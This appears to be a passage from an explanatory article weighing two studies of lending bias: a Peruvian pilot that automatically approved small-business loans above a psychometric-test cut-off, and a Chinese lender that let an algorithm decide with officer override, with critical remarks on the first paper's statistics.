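Average profit can also hide differences in how officers treat particular groups. *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026), a World Bank working paper, examines a pilot at a large Peruvian bank in 2012 and 2013. Small-business owners took a test of personality, intelligence and honesty on a tablet. Those who scored above a cut-off automatically received a loan offer for an amount based on their score. Loan officers assessed the other applicants, visited their businesses and had more freedom over the loan amount.

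Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be similar, so the researchers compared men and women on each side. Below the cut-off, the bank offered loans to about 80% of both groups, but about 30% of the women took out a new loan from any lender within six months, compared with 48% of the men. This gap was 18 percentage points after allowing for differences such as age and sales, and it disappeared above the cut-off.

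Women below the cut-off also received smaller loans, which may be why fewer of them accepted. The paper reports that the loans were 61% smaller, but its regression used the logarithm of the loan amount, so the coefficient of −0.606 means they were about 45% smaller. The estimate is based on 187 borrowers on both sides of the cut-off and narrowly misses significance at the 5% level.

The researchers found no sign that automatic approval led to more defaults. Women were less likely to default than men on both sides of the cut-off, which counts against the idea that officers offered women worse terms because they were riskier borrowers. But the evidence that automation removed the bias is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The change in the take-up gap at the cut-off was just short of significance at the 5% level (279 applicants), and the change in the loan-size gap was well short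 of it. The pilot also changed both the decision-maker and the basis for the decision for applicants above the cut-off.

A lender may not have to remove its officers to get this kind of benefit. A different team, Yanting Chen and co-authors, studied another Chinese lender that first gave its officers credit scores as advice. The scores had no discernible effect on the officers' bias against borrowers from outside the area. The lender later let an algorithm make the decision and allowed officers to override it. The gap between how much local and non-local borrowers could borrow against their collateral then narrowed substantially, and the difference in their default rates did not widen. Officers made only modest changes to the algorithm's decisions.
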